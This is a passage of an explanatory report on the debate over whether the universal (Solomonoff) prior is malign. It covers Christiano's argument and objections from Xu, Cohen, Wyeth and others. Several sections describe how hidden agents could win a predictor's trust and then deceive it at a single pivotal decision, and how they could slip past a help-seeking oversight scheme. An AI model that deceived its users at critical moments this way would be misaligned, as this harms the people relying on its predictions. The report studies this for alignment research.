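# Objections to the claim that the universal prior is malign

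## The universal prior and the claim in dispute

The universal prior is a probability distribution over the sequences that computer programs can generate. Ray Solomonoff introduced it in 1964 to formalize the problem of predicting what comes next in data from an unknown source. He included every program that could have produced the data and gave the most weight to the short ones, which makes the prior a mathematical version of Occam's razor. Nobody can carry out the calculation in full, and the prior serves mainly as an ideal of good prediction.

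In 2016 Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend), published a blog post called *What does the universal prior actually look like?* He argued that the universal prior is flawed because some short programs simulate worlds containing intelligent beings, and some of those beings would have reason to make their world's output match an observer's data for as long as it suited them, and then to mislead the observer. Most of the debate since has taken place in forum posts and comments. *Malign Prior Arguments*, an index page on the forum LessWrong, lists posts on both sides from 2018 onwards.

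### Programs and their weights

A universal machine is a computer that can imitate any other computer, given a description of it. It is much like an ordinary programming language. For a fixed universal machine whose programs are strings of 0s and 1s, each program amounts to the hypothesis that some data are its output. The description length of that hypothesis is the program's length in bits.

The universal prior gives a program of ℓ bits the weight 2^(−ℓ). *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* builds this rule up from coin tosses. If the whole history of the world were a string of random bits, its past would carry no information about its future and prediction would be hopeless. Suppose instead that chance picked the program, one coin toss per bit, and that the machine then worked out the history. The tosses spell out any given program of ℓ bits with probability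 2^(−ℓ). (Each program has to mark its own end, so that no program is the beginning of another; the weights then add up to at most one.) The probability that the data begin with a string x is the total weight of the programs that agree with x:

M(x) = sum of 2^(−ℓ(p)) over all programs p whose output begins with x.

A hypothesis can get its weight from one short program or from many longer ones that print the same output. For instance, 1,024 programs of 30 bits together weigh as much as one program of 20 bits. For convenience, the "length" of a hypothesis means the length of a single program with the same total weight.

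Solomonoff induction predicts by Bayesian updating from the universal prior. It multiplies each hypothesis's prior weight by the probability the hypothesis assigned to the data seen so far, then rescales the results to sum to one. A deterministic program assigns the data a probability of either 1 or 0, so updating either keeps the program or eliminates it. An inductor is anyone or anything that predicts this way, exactly or approximately.

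Mark Xu's essay *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020), the best-known restatement of Christiano's argument, illustrates the procedure with the string 0101. To predict the next bit, the inductor compares M(01010) with M(01011). Two programs can be added to this example. Program A is 12 bits long and prints 01 over and over. Program B is 20 bits long and prints 0101 followed by only 1s. A starts with 2^8, or 256, times the weight of B. Both programs predict the first four bits correctly, so A still weighs 256 times as much as B after those bits. If no other programs remained by then, the inductor would give 0 a probability of 256/257, about 99.6%. If the next bit were 1 instead, A would be eliminated and B would have all the remaining weight.

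If the two programs swap lengths, so that B is the 12-bit program, the inductor sees the same four bits but is 99.6% sure that the next one will be 1. It would be just as sure if the programs had agreed on the first four billion bits, because its confidence depends only on their lengths.

The universal prior is uncomputable. Knowing M(x) exactly would require knowing, for every program, whether it will ever print x, and no general procedure can determine that. One can run all programs in parallel and add the weight of each when it prints x. This gives increasingly good estimates from below, but one can never be sure how much weight is still missing. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist asks in *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* (2024) how simulated beings could search for users of a prior that neither they nor anyone else can compute.

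The prior also depends on the choice of universal machine, which *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) describes as a big open question in the field. Switching machines provably changes the length of the shortest program for a string by at most a constant, roughly the length of a translator between the two machines. The number of wrong predictions on a deterministic computable sequence also stays bounded with any choice of machine. But the constant can be large, and a difference of 100 bits changes a weight by a factor of 2^100, or about 10^30, so these bounds offer little assurance to someone making a single decision.

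Xu illustrates a more dangerous form of this dependence on the machine with an invented programming language in which the programmer must type every letter ten times, except inside quotation marks. The shortest way to write almost anything in this language is to call a command that runs quoted text as ordinary Python, and to put the real program inside the quotation marks. So the shortest program for a task may run through another system, such as the simulated world in Christiano's argument, and inherit any security holes that system has.

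### Christiano's argument in outline

In Christiano's example of how the prior might be used, an inductor receives the bits recorded by a camera, and economically significant decisions depend on its predictions. *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* describes a more ambitious use. A person will spend a year thinking in a sealed room and then write down some conclusions, and at the start of that year, users ask an inductor what those conclusions will be. Anyone who could influence the answer would in effect be advising people who believe they are hearing from a colleague.

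Many programs would predict such data correctly. Xu considers predicting what a certain person will type. One program simulates that person and the room, another simulates the whole Earth, and a third simulates the universe from its beginning and then reads off the typing. The prior gives shorter programs more weight regardless of their running time, and the simulation of the entire universe may well be the shortest of the three, because the initial state of a universe can be much simpler than the state of one planet in the middle of its history. The intended hypothesis is a program that models the real source of the data in this way and reads the data off it. The pointer is the part of that program that specifies where in the simulated world to look.

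The fourth entry on Xu's list is a program that simulates a different universe whose inhabitants have some reason to simulate ours. Christiano's argument for taking such programs seriously goes roughly as follows.

1. Some very short programs simulate worlds with intelligent life. Simple laws can produce rich behaviour, and Christiano expected that Turing machines (idealized computers) with only two to four internal states could run a physics hospitable to life. Over a long enough run, life would probably appear in such a world, spread, and come to control much of it.

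2. To count as a hypothesis about data, the program also needs an output channel, a rule by which it turns part of the simulated world into output bits. In a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change according to a fixed rule, the channel might be one particular cell, read at regular intervals.

3. Some of the inhabitants work out their own physics, find it simple, and realize that their behaviour is therefore reflected in the universal prior. They consider which ways of reading bits out of their world would be shortest to describe, and take control of those places.

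4. They look for worlds in which someone bases important decisions on the universal prior, and they output the data that the inductor there is receiving. The program that contains them keeps predicting correctly and keeps its weight, while countless others drop out.

5. When a decision comes up that they care about, they output something else, chosen for its effect on whoever relies on the prediction.

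Christiano called these inhabitants consequentialists, meaning only that they have preferences about outcomes and act on them. This report calls them manipulators, and it calls a program that simulates a world whose inhabitants control the program's output a manipulator hypothesis. The manipulators' influence is acausal, meaning that it works without causal contact between their world and the inductor's. This is possible because an inductor that weighs all programs in effect simulates the manipulators, and they can reason about what it will do with the result.

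The argument does not require every civilization to behave this way. If one in a thousand does, the manipulator hypothesis becomes about 10 bits longer, since 2^10 is 1,024, and Christiano thought the true share was much higher. He concluded that manipulators are certainly one component of the universal prior, and probably the largest, perhaps by far, when someone uses the prior for an important decision. Participants in the debate have settled on calling a prior malign when manipulators largely control its predictions in such cases.

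### What each hypothesis costs

The toy example already contains the arithmetic. Let L_I be the length of the intended hypothesis and L_M the length of the manipulator hypothesis. For as long as both predict every bit correctly, Bayesian updating multiplies both weights by 1, and the odds between them stay where the prior put them:

odds of manipulator to intended hypothesis = 2^(−L_M) / 2^(−L_I) = 2^(L_I − L_M).

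If the manipulator hypothesis is 10 bits shorter, the odds are 1,024 to 1 in its favour, and at the moment of deviation the inductor's predictions follow the manipulators. If it is 10 bits longer, its probability is only about one in a thousand. The amount of data does not change these odds, so a long record of success gives no protection against this kind of failure. The dispute is therefore about the difference in length between the two programs, since anything both must contain cancels out.

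L_I has to cover the laws and initial conditions of the real universe and then the pointer, which specifies the planet, the device on it, the starting moment, and the rule for converting the device's physical states into 0s and 1s. Christiano thinks the pointer takes many bits to specify, because a camera is not a natural object in terms of fundamental physics and a universe offers an enormous number of other places to look.

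L_M has to cover the laws and initial conditions of some world with life in it, though the manipulators' world may be simpler than the real one. It also has to cover an output channel that the inhabitants can both identify and control, including the time at which reading begins. More bits are needed because the inhabitants may not take up the project at all (the 10 bits mentioned above) and because they have to aim at the right target. Manipulators who spread their effort evenly over a million data streams match any particular one with a probability of one in a million, which adds 20 bits. It makes no difference whether one adds those bits to L_M or lets the hypothesis lose them as the data come in.

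The manipulators' hypothesis needs fewer bits to specify the target because of what Christiano calls the anthropic update. The intended hypothesis has to single out one sensor from everything in the universe. Manipulators choose from a far smaller set because they care only about data streams on which someone bases an important decision, and the program does not have to define "important". Xu roughly estimates that ignoring everyone whose universal machine makes the manipulators' own world long to describe shortens the description by 20 to 30 bits, and that ignoring unimportant decisions shortens it by about 10 more.

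Xu also estimated how many bytes it would take to specify the manipulators' world, using Conway's Game of Life, a cellular automaton with very simple rules. Hobbyists who compete to write the shortest programs have implemented it in 6 to 96 bytes, depending on the language. Xu allows 8 bytes for a starting pattern from which intelligent life would grow and 2 bytes for a rule that reads a cell at long intervals, for a total of perhaps 16 bytes, with 10 to 1,000 as a reasonable range. By comparison, he allows at least a million bytes to specify that an important decision is under way, that someone is using the universal prior to make it, and that they are using one particular machine.

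The contrast is striking, but it does not compare L_M with L_I. The sixteen bytes specify only a world with life and a cell to read. L_M must also cover inhabitants who know about that cell, want to use it and choose the right data to send through it, so the figure is closer to a lower bound on L_M than to an estimate of it. Xu admits that the starting pattern is also a guess. He infers its size from the small patterns known to grow forever or to copy themselves, which are far simpler than intelligent life. No one has calculated either length for a realistic case, and people who agree on the argument's structure can still differ by dozens of bits on the answer.

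### Four separate claims

"The universal prior is malign" can stand for any of several claims, and a critic can consistently accept some of them and deny others.

1. Manipulators have some weight in the universal prior.
2. They have most of the weight where important decisions are at stake.
3. An inductor that gives them that much weight is making a mistake.
4. The problem matters for predictors that people can build.

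It is hard to deny that manipulators have some weight. The prior includes every program, and Xu points out that the argument is closer to an existence claim than to a claim about all simulated worlds, because it needs only one simple world with interested inhabitants. But that weight could be as small as 2^(−1000), which would be too little to worry about. Manipulators have most of the weight only if L_M is smaller than L_I, a quantitative claim that general remarks about the strangeness of infinite sets of programs cannot establish. Even a majority of the weight might not give manipulators control, if different groups of them want opposite things.

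Even if manipulators do hold most of the weight, the inductor may not be making a mistake. If many civilizations really do run simulations of situations like the inductor's, it may well be inside one of them, and its expectation that the data will soon take an odd turn could be perfectly reasonable. Cole Wyeth's *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* (2025) identifies a different fault in the prior. Anything that makes predictions about the universe is part of the universe, yet Solomonoff induction has no built-in expectation of running on a computer inside the world it predicts. Wyeth thinks this oversight lends Christiano's argument some credence and may give manipulators an opening, but still has many reservations about whether the argument works.

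On practical importance the division runs along other lines again. Xu conceded that the conclusion might be irrelevant to the real world, given how difficult the prior is to compute. A review posted beneath Xu's essay objects that this treats the trouble as a quirk of Solomonoff induction. The reviewer holds that any sufficiently powerful AI is exposed to it if it favours simple explanations, frames its hypotheses directly in terms of its own observations, and can reason well enough to work out what other civilizations would want to simulate. Charlie Steiner took the relaxed view in the title of a 2022 post, *The Solomonoff prior is malign. It's not a big deal.*

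The cut-off inductor is a natural test case for these opinions. It is a computable version of Solomonoff induction that considers only programs below a fixed length and running time. A strict enough limit on running time would exclude manipulators, because they need time to evolve, understand their own physics and study other worlds before they can output a useful bit. The limit might also exclude the intended hypothesis, if that hypothesis has to simulate a universe from its beginning to find one camera.

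## Is the true hypothesis the shorter program?

Manipulators can mislead an inductor only if they first predict its data correctly. In 2018, a commenter on LessWrong used this requirement to make the most natural objection to Christiano's argument. The programs in the universal prior take no input and print bits. A manipulative program would have to print, say, a million bits that match the inductor's data and then switch to something else, while an honest program could print the same million bits and carry on. The commenter argued that both must encode enough about the real world to get the first million bits right, but the manipulative one must also encode the switch, so it is longer and has less weight. If the switch took 30 bits to encode, the odds against the manipulators would be about a billion to one.

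### Why the extra part costs nothing to write

Christiano replied that a short program can run a long one as a subroutine. The objection might prove that a manipulative program cannot be faster than an honest one, since the manipulative program has to do the honest one's calculations as well as its own, but the universal prior ignores speed.

The commenter answered with a case in which a short program X generates and runs the code of a long program Y, and a further piece of code, Z, then tampers with Y's output. Without Z, the program is even shorter and gives Y's output unaltered.

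Christiano compared this reasoning to the claim that the shortest program for the universe must be longer than the shortest program for the Earth in 1997, because simulating the universe involves simulating the Earth in 1997. The claim is false because a whole can be easier to describe than one of its parts. For example, a program that prints all the whole numbers in order needs perhaps a few dozen bits. Its output includes every number with a million digits, and almost any one of those would take more than three million bits to describe by itself.

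A description of the manipulative program persuaded the commenter. The program runs a simple cellular automaton and outputs the value at location X once every T steps, starting from step T0. None of its code models the inductor's world or instructs it to start deceiving anyone. The automaton's inhabitants do the modelling, and they deceive when it suits them, as beings with aims naturally would. There is therefore no Z to delete, and making the program honest would require adding text, such as an instruction to find the inhabitants' model of the target and print its predictions instead of the contents of the cell. After reading this description, the commenter went back to Christiano's post, said that it suddenly made sense, and reported seeing no obvious holes in it.

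Part of the objection still holds. As the same commenter had said in passing, if the data streams behind important decisions are easy to find, they should be easy for honest programs to find too. Christiano accepted that the best honest program may well be something like "find the important strings that someone is trying to predict with the universal prior". But unlike the manipulators' program, it would have to define "important" in its own text, and in very few bits to compete. Whether the definition can be that short depends on how many bits pointers take.

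Another commenter restated the objection in terms of chance events. An honest hypothesis has to specify a world, the outcomes of its random events and a location. Manipulators seem to need all of that plus a world and a location of their own. Christiano agreed that they face the same guessing task as the inductor, and his answer amounts to a small calculation. Let w_T be the prior weight of the intended hypothesis (T for truth) and w_M the weight of the manipulators who output the same stream. Suppose that manipulators control a fraction f of the whole prior, and that the streams on which someone bases an important decision together make up a fraction g. If the manipulators imitated programs at random, in proportion to their prior weight, the inductor's stream would get only f × w_T from them, and they would always lose to the truth, as the objection predicts. If they imitate only important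 streams, they choose from a list with total weight g. The stream's share of their effort rises to w_T / g, and so

w_M = f × w_T / g, or w_M / w_T = f / g.

If f were one in a billion and g one in a trillion (both figures are invented), the manipulators would outweigh the true hypothesis by a thousand to one, even though they had to single out the same stream. Christiano thought f was probably much larger than g, but nobody has measured either.

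The calculation assumes that manipulators have unlimited computing power, and Christiano conceded that this might matter. In some cases only an exact simulation of the inductor's history would predict the data well, and such a simulation could require too much computation to run. The manipulators would then predict the data less well, and the universal prior might be benign once conditioned on real data. He thought this should hardly reassure anyone building an agent that reasons about the prior, since the agent could not recognize an exactly accurate history any better than the simulators could. So the need to predict the data first may still hinder the manipulators, but only by requiring more computation, which the prior does not directly penalize.

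### Streams for which the objection holds

In a separate discussion, a commenter tried to defend the objection by arguing that important streams tend to be simple. If many people find a stream useful to predict, there should be a simple underlying reason, and that reason should give the true hypothesis a short way to compute the stream. On this view, processes that take many bits to specify are rare, so they seldom matter. Christiano disagreed, replying that a camera a robot uses to make decisions is more important than other spots on Earth but no simpler to specify.

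Some streams do have very short honest programs, and for them the 2018 objection is correct. Marcus Hutter, a computer scientist who has proved many of the basic results about Solomonoff induction, gives a bound in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (2007) that makes it precise. Let K(n) be the length of the shortest program that prints the number n, and let C be the length of the shortest program that prints the data up to step n. Up to constant factors, the probability that Solomonoff induction gives to a wrong bit at step n lies between

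2^(−K(n)) and 2^(2C − K(n)).

Suppose every entry in a record of ravens is a 1, for "black". Here C is a small constant, so the probability of a 0 at step n is roughly 2^(−K(n)), which is no more than about 1/n for most values of n. A program that predicts a 0 at exactly that step has to print 1s and also contain a description of the step, so in this case it is an honest predictor plus something extra.

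The same is true of the digits of π and the output of any other short program, however long it takes to run. An inductor used only to predict such outputs would be safe from manipulators even if no human could check its answers. If Xu's guess of 16 bytes for the manipulators' world is about right, the inductor is safe whenever the correct program is shorter than 128 bits.

Suppose instead that the data come from a camera and that the true hypothesis is a 1,000-bit program. The upper limit in Hutter's bound is then 2^(2000 − K(n)), which is at least 1, and so rules nothing out, until K(n) passes 2,000. Any number can be described by its binary digits plus a little extra, so K(n) cannot reach 2,000 until the record is more than 2^1900 bits long. For the data that people would actually want to predict, then, no theorem supports the objection, and it again depends on how two unknown program lengths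 compare.

### A limit on the total error

Another result limits the total damage that manipulators can do to an inductor's predictions before the inductor gives their program little weight. This limit holds for every stream, whichever program is shorter.

The usual measure is log loss, which is −log2(p) bits for a predictor that gave probability p to what then happened. The loss is 0 bits if the predictor was certain of the right outcome, 1 bit if it gave that outcome a probability of 1/2, and 10 bits if it gave it a probability of 1/1,024. Sterkenburg (2026) proves in *Solomonoff Induction* that the total loss of a weighted mixture of predictors exceeds that of any member by at most −log2(w) bits, where w is the member's prior weight. This holds for every data sequence of any length.

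Applied to the whole universal prior, the theorem caps the excess loss at L_I bits, the length of the intended hypothesis. An inductor spends most of this allowance early on, while it is still finding out what kind of data it is receiving. The manipulators' part of the loss comes later, when other hypotheses have dropped out and the two that matter are the intended hypothesis, with weight w_T, and the manipulators, with weight w_M. Let T(x) and M(x) be the probabilities that these two give to the remaining data x. The inductor gives x the probability

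P(x) = (w_T × T(x) + w_M × M(x)) / (w_T + w_M).

The manipulators' term cannot be negative, so P(x) is at least w_T × T(x) / (w_T + w_M). Taking logarithms gives

excess loss = log2(T(x) / P(x)) ≤ log2((w_T + w_M) / w_T) = log2(1 + w_M / w_T).

The formula comes from tracking the total weight of the surviving hypotheses. Whenever the inductor predicts something false and then sees the truth, the hypotheses that made the false prediction permanently lose weight. Each bit of loss corresponds to halving the surviving weight. That weight can't fall below w_T, because the intended hypothesis survives every test.

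If the manipulators' hypothesis is 10 bits shorter than the truth, w_M / w_T is 2^10 and the limit is log2(1,025), or just over 10 bits. They can use all of it on a single occasion, when the inductor gives the false outcome a probability of 1,024/1,025, about 99.9%. Once the true outcome is observed, the manipulators have no weight left. Or they can spread it over ten occasions. Half of the total weight predicts a false outcome on the first occasion, half of what remains does so on the second, and so on, so the inductor gives the false outcome a probability of 50% each time. To do this, the manipulators have to divide themselves into groups that depart from the truth at different times.

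| Manipulators' weight relative to the truth | Limit on excess loss | False predictions held at 99.9% | Held at 90% | Held at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2^(−10) | 0.0014 bits | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 bit | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2^10 | 10 bits | 1 | 3 | 10 |
| 2^100 | 100 bits | 10 | 30 | 100 |

Each number in the last three columns assumes that the manipulators use their whole allowance at that level of confidence. If their program is 10 bits longer than the true hypothesis's, they matter only to decisions that a one-in-a-thousand risk would change.

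The same limit can be expressed with probabilities instead of logarithms. Hutter shows that, for data from a deterministic source, the probabilities a mixture gives to wrong next bits add up to at most the natural logarithm of 1/w over all future time. With the two hypotheses here, that sum is at most about 6.9 if the manipulators are 10 bits ahead and at most about 0.001 if they are 10 bits behind.

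### Whether one well-timed error is enough

Commenters under *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* disagreed about whether such limits guarantee that an inductor works well. One was content to rely on the error bounds. Another replied that the bounds hold only on average or in the long run, so a hypothesis with goals of its own can easily satisfy them by predicting well almost always and choosing carefully when to be wrong. This commenter offered up to $400 for a post explaining how error bounds could rule out such hypotheses. The first commenter correctly pointed out that the bound covers the total error over all the data, not an average. But someone who needs to deceive the inductor only once can do so within a total error of ten bits.

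Hutter's own paper, *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, also notes that total bounds suit settings where predictions continue indefinitely, but that after a fixed number of observations they guarantee nothing about the next one.

A single false prediction can also be very long. In the earlier example, a user asks an inductor what a person will write after a year of thinking in a sealed room. If the manipulators are 10 bits ahead, the inductor gives the genuine text a probability of about one in a thousand and gives nearly all the rest to a text the manipulators chose. The resulting loss is 10 bits whether the text is a sentence or a book, because the inductor incurs it only at the first character where the false text differs from the genuine one. The manipulators could therefore include detailed instructions for building a machine without exceeding the loss their lead allows.

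They may avoid even that penalty. The inductor penalizes them only when it receives the true data, and many predictions are never checked. If users ask what would follow from each of two plans and then choose the first, nobody finds out whether the forecast for the second was honest. A comment under Wyeth's post makes a related point about promises and threats. Suppose the inductor's user believes that some simulator will reward obedience. If the user obeys and no reward arrives, the belief loses weight. But if the user obeys because they believe disobedience will be punished, that belief is never tested. Another commenter added that the user may discover a broken promise too late, after doing something irreversible such as handing over power.

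Many ordinary uses are still safe. Hutter also proves a bound on the loss from decisions, provided that no single prediction can lead to a loss of more than one unit. If the intended hypothesis would have led to no losses and the manipulators are 10 bits ahead, someone who always acts on the inductor's predictions loses at most about 14 units over all time. That is negligible for a service that makes millions of weather forecasts of similar importance. But if one of the decisions could destroy a civilization, the unit has to be the loss of a civilization, and a limit of 14 is no protection. Hutter's *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* proves that Solomonoff induction makes finitely many errors on data from a computable source whenever a predictor who knew the true probabilities would do so. This result has the same limitation, since one of those errors could be fatal.

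A designer can try to make better use of the finite allowance by having the program ask for help whenever its leading hypotheses disagree. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021) develops this idea for a program that learns to imitate a human demonstrator. The program keeps a set of top models and asks the demonstrator when they disagree about what the demonstrator would do. A model belongs to the set if its current weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of all models with at least as much weight. If the true model is in the set, any manipulative model in the set that departs from it causes a disagreement, and the demonstrator's answer removes the manipulative model.

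But α has to be small enough to keep the truth in the set. With manipulators 10 bits ahead, the truth has one part in 1,025 of the weight, so an α of 0.01 would exclude it, while 0.0005 would include it. With manipulators 100 bits ahead, α would have to be below 10^(−30). *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* acknowledges that choosing α well requires estimating the true model's prior weight, but offers no general guidance on how to do so. The method also requires the true model to be among those considered, which is often unrealistic. The truth doesn't have to be the shortest program, but users need to know roughly how much longer it might be, and no one has yet worked that out for a realistic case.

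### Whether manipulators lose weight by waiting

Even if one error is enough, the manipulators still have to choose when to cause it, and Wyeth argues that their opportunities become rarer. *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* treats all the hypotheses on which simulators intervene as one hypothesis with an unknown time of intervention. A full description of each case must specify that time, so most of the weight falls on moments with short descriptions. Wyeth suggests that having a short description is one way to define a pivotal moment. The prior can contain at most 2^20 programs of 20 bits or fewer, so at most about a million moments can have descriptions that short. As these moments pass without intervention, the inductor should learn that it is not in the kind of simulation where anyone intervenes.

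Hutter's analysis of the raven record shows the same pattern on a small scale. The inductor assigns a higher probability to an exception at step 2^20 than at a random step nearby, because 2^20 is easier to describe. At most such easily described steps no exception occurs, and because the probabilities assigned to exceptions have a finite sum, they cannot stay this high indefinitely.

Wyeth considers this counting argument clear-cut but does not think it answers Christiano, because the descriptions lengthen slowly. At one bit of data per second, a typical moment takes about 25 bits to specify at the end of the first year and about 45 after a million years. Fear of intervention could affect an inductor's users for a very long time, especially around important decisions.

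The counting argument has another gap if the manipulators are patient. Each program can first depart from the true data only once, so the programs shorter than a 1,000-bit intended hypothesis can spoil at most 2^1000 moments, which is finite but more than any user will live through. The manipulators lose weight at an uneventful moment only if some of them had planned to act then. If programs with a tenth of their remaining weight had planned to act at each pivotal moment, 66 uneventful ones would erase a lead of 1,024 to 1 over the true hypothesis. If they all wait for the same decision, they keep their whole lead until then. Christiano agreed, when asked, that enough observations would eventually eliminate the manipulators' programs, but not before a critical prediction that the manipulators wanted to influence.

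In an earlier comment that Wyeth quotes, Wei Dai proposed a way for manipulators to intervene often without reducing the weight of their simulations. He imagines a civilization that has colonized its universe and runs a trillion physical reconstructions of the inductor's world at once, each with hidden machines that can alter crucial events. After an intervention has played out for a while, the simulators shut that copy down and use the freed resources to start a new one from the record in which nobody has intervened. The number of copies that match everything the inductor has seen therefore stays constant. Wei Dai concludes that the combined weight of the simulations does not fall relative to the real world, however long the inductor goes without noticing anything odd.

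Taken literally, Wei Dai's argument conflicts with the limit on total error. Solomonoff induction starts with a fixed set of programs and can only eliminate them. A program that reads its output from the thousandth restarted copy had its weight in the prior from the beginning, as part of w_M, so the restart adds nothing to it. The number of copies doesn't help much either. A reply under Wyeth's post points out that running a trillion simulations instead of one does not give a civilization a trillion times the weight, since a program that reads from one copy has to specify which. Wei Dai's conclusion would follow if the inductor reassigned probability at every moment across the currently running copies it might be in, but Solomonoff induction does not do this.

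Restarting can still make the decline much slower. Suppose the manipulators' weight is spread over successive copies so that the k-th has a share of 1/(k(k+1)). These shares add up to 1, and after k interventions have failed to occur, 1/(k+1) of the weight is left. Manipulators who began 10 bits ahead would then draw level with the true hypothesis only after 1,023 moments without an intervention, compared with 66 if they had staked a tenth of their remaining weight each time. However, the inductor would assign a probability of about one half to an intervention at the first moment, falling to about 1% by the hundredth.

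## Can simulated agents find and control their output channel?

Manipulators can reach an inductor only through their program's output channel, the rule that reads bits out of their world. They did not choose this rule and never see its output. In 2018 the LessWrong user X4vier argued that any channel they could use would be unnatural and therefore long to describe. In a cellular automaton, for example, most simple rules for reading out bits start at the beginning of time. By the time anyone evolves who wants to send a message, such a rule has already produced a vast string that nobody controlled.

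Christiano replied that the camera in the intended hypothesis is just as unnatural. Cameras did not exist at the beginning of time either, so a program that reads one also has to wait for the right moment and find the right object. The odds depend only on how much more natural one channel is than the other, and he found it hard to see how the camera could be the more natural one.

X4vier accepted that both sides face the problem but noted that the pointer makes up nearly all of the intended hypothesis's length. If the manipulators' channel took as many bits to specify as an honest program's camera, they would have little or no lead. Christiano's argument therefore requires their channel to take far fewer bits. He thought it would, because manipulators can look for the least awkward channel in their world. X4vier agreed after this reply, which also appealed to the anthropic update.

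X4vier suggested that finding the output channel might take a lot of computation, because manipulators might need to simulate their own universe to work out which channels were plausible. Christiano thought they mainly needed a simple model of their own physics. Even if this proved too hard in 90% of worlds, he argued, the other 10% would still have a tenth of the weight, a loss of just over 3 bits. It would take many separate obstacles of that size to make a difference.

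### Waiting for a civilization

The program also has to contain some instruction to wait. In a separate LessWrong discussion, a commenter doubted that a short program could do this, since specifying a start time late enough for life to evolve, understand its physics and think about the prior would seem to take a huge number of bits. The same commenter then got around this by having the program monitor one location and start recording when a particular short pattern appears there. If the pattern never occurs naturally, the inhabitants can take as long as they like before producing it.

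Such a trigger can take few bits to describe. A run of a hundred 1s takes only a few more bits than a run of ten, yet in a cell that behaves like coin tosses it would appear by chance only about once in 10^30 readings. The inhabitants still have to guess which pattern triggers the program, but they could write out each likely pattern in turn, followed by the whole message. Another commenter pointed out that the intended hypothesis needs a start time too. The manipulators' program can use a method similar to the one that hypothesis uses to find the moment when someone switched on the camera.

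### Cohen's argument from ignorance

A commenter in 2018 doubted that intelligence would help the manipulators find their channel, because those who survive updating are the ones who happened to write in the right cell, with no observations to guide them to it. The commenter also suspected that a larger world, which gives its inhabitants more computing power, would make the channel harder to find, and wondered whether there was a theorem showing this.

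Michael Cohen, an AI safety researcher, developed the doubt about intelligence into a detailed argument in *Response to what does the universal prior actually look like* (2021). He treats the universal prior as a mixture of Turing machines. Each machine has an input tape of random bits, several work tapes for calculation, and an output tape. The machines with n internal states share a total weight of 6/(π²n²) equally. The simulated world and its inhabitants exist on the work tapes. The machine writes on the output tape but never reads from it, so nothing written there can affect the inhabitants' world. They could discover all their laws of physics, down to the instructions for the work tapes, and still have no evidence about what the machine writes on the output tape.

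Cohen illustrates this with a machine that has ten internal states, two work tapes and one input tape. At each step it reads three binary symbols, which gives eight combinations for each state and 80 in total. For each of the 80 there is a separate output instruction, which can be "write 0 and move on", "write 1 and move on" or "do nothing". These instructions are independent of the ones that run the world. That leaves 3^80 possibilities, about 1.5 × 10^38, all equally likely. The inhabitants' ignorance amounts to

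log2(3^80) = 80 × log2(3) ≈ 127 bits.

No amount of thought can reduce it. Suppose the inhabitants pick a rule R to act on with probability q(R), and let H be the entropy of the true distribution of rules, here 127 bits. Then a standard inequality says that

average of log2 q(true rule) ≤ −H.

The simulated agents do best by this measure if they guess each rule exactly as often as it is true. Neither being cleverer nor building a conspicuous beacon helps. Cohen thinks building a beacon assumes that whatever is important to the workings of the world is also important to the output, though the instructions for running the world and for producing the output are unrelated.

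He considers one possible source of evidence, the inhabitants' own existence, but it helps them little. If they assume that somebody is running their machine to make predictions, they can infer that its output has matched some real data stream so far. A machine whose output has matched is probably one of the simplest that print that stream. If the bits came from a simple part of the inhabitants' world, a much simpler machine could have printed them. The inhabitants should therefore expect the output to depend on the most complicated features of their civilization, which are hard to change and which other people care about.

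Cohen suggests that the simulated agents could at most make their whole world go the way they want the observers to think the observers' own world will go. In their place, he would try to show that virtue is rewarded and that nuclear waste is cheap to store, but he considers even this a long shot.

Christiano agreed that agents in a world whose output has already begun are poorly placed to manipulate anyone. His argument concerns programs whose output channel has not yet started, just as the program for a camera prints nothing until the camera exists. Cohen may well be right that most simple machines containing life would start printing long before the life appeared, but Christiano's argument only requires that exceptions not be too rare.

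### What happens after a wrong guess

Cohen tried to isolate the disagreement with a simple case in which the manipulators care only about making the next output bit a 1. Under his prior, all their actions seem equally good, because for every machine that would print a 1 in response to a given action, there is an equally likely one that would print a 0.

Christiano's answer depends on the manipulators having a more specific aim, which is to make the inductor predict a 1 after a string x that it has already seen. They know x from studying the inductor's world, so they transmit all of x followed by a 1. He imagined them encoding the string in extremely energetic photons, using one frequency for 1 and another for 0. If the channel maps the frequencies to the opposite bits, every bit of the output is flipped. The output then disagrees with the inductor's data from the first bit, so the inductor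 discards the program before it can predict a 0 after x.

Most other misreadings also lose almost all their weight. A channel that scrambles the message into something like a series of coin tosses matches a million bits of data with probability 2^(−1,000,000). A channel might read all of x correctly and reverse only the final bit, but its rule would have to specify where the reversal begins, which typically takes about 20 bits for a string of a million bits. Almost all the surviving weight therefore belongs to channels that print what the manipulators intended.

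Christiano did accept a narrower version of Cohen's point. Manipulators cannot raise the share of all output strings that begin with a 1, because any gain in one machine comes with an equal loss in its mirror image. But the same manipulators exist in infinitely many machines, which contain the same world and differ only in how they print. They only need the machines that print x followed by 1 to outweigh those that print x followed by 0, even though nearly all the others print rubbish.

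So the manipulators' ignorance reduces their weight without corrupting their message. The intended hypothesis also loses weight, because it has to specify its own output rule. Christiano made this point about the symmetry between 0 and 1, which halves the manipulators' chance of guessing correctly but also halves the weight of the programs that read the camera. The same reasoning applies to all 127 bits in Cohen's example, since the intended hypothesis needs the right output instructions just as much.

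Cohen also thought it irrational to act on such a guess. Sensible agents choose a certain reward of 0.9 over an even chance of 1 or nothing, rather than tossing a coin and then acting as if they knew how the gamble would turn out. He complained that in Christiano's story the inhabitants ignore their uncertainty at one step after another, for a few bits each time, until their own reasoning explains hardly any of their behaviour. In his view, a civilization would act this way only if it were deliberately programmed to, or if it held superstitions that happened to be true.

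This seems too strict. A person can buy a lottery ticket without believing that its number will win, and manipulators can write to a channel without believing that it is the output channel, because their effort makes a difference only if it is. Christiano similarly replied that they can always guess at random, so if they want influence over the prior and choose the best strategy, they will do at least as well as by guessing. Cohen's remark does bear on their motives, specifically whether they would want to use any resources at such odds, even if they acted with only 1% probability.

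### Which channels are likely

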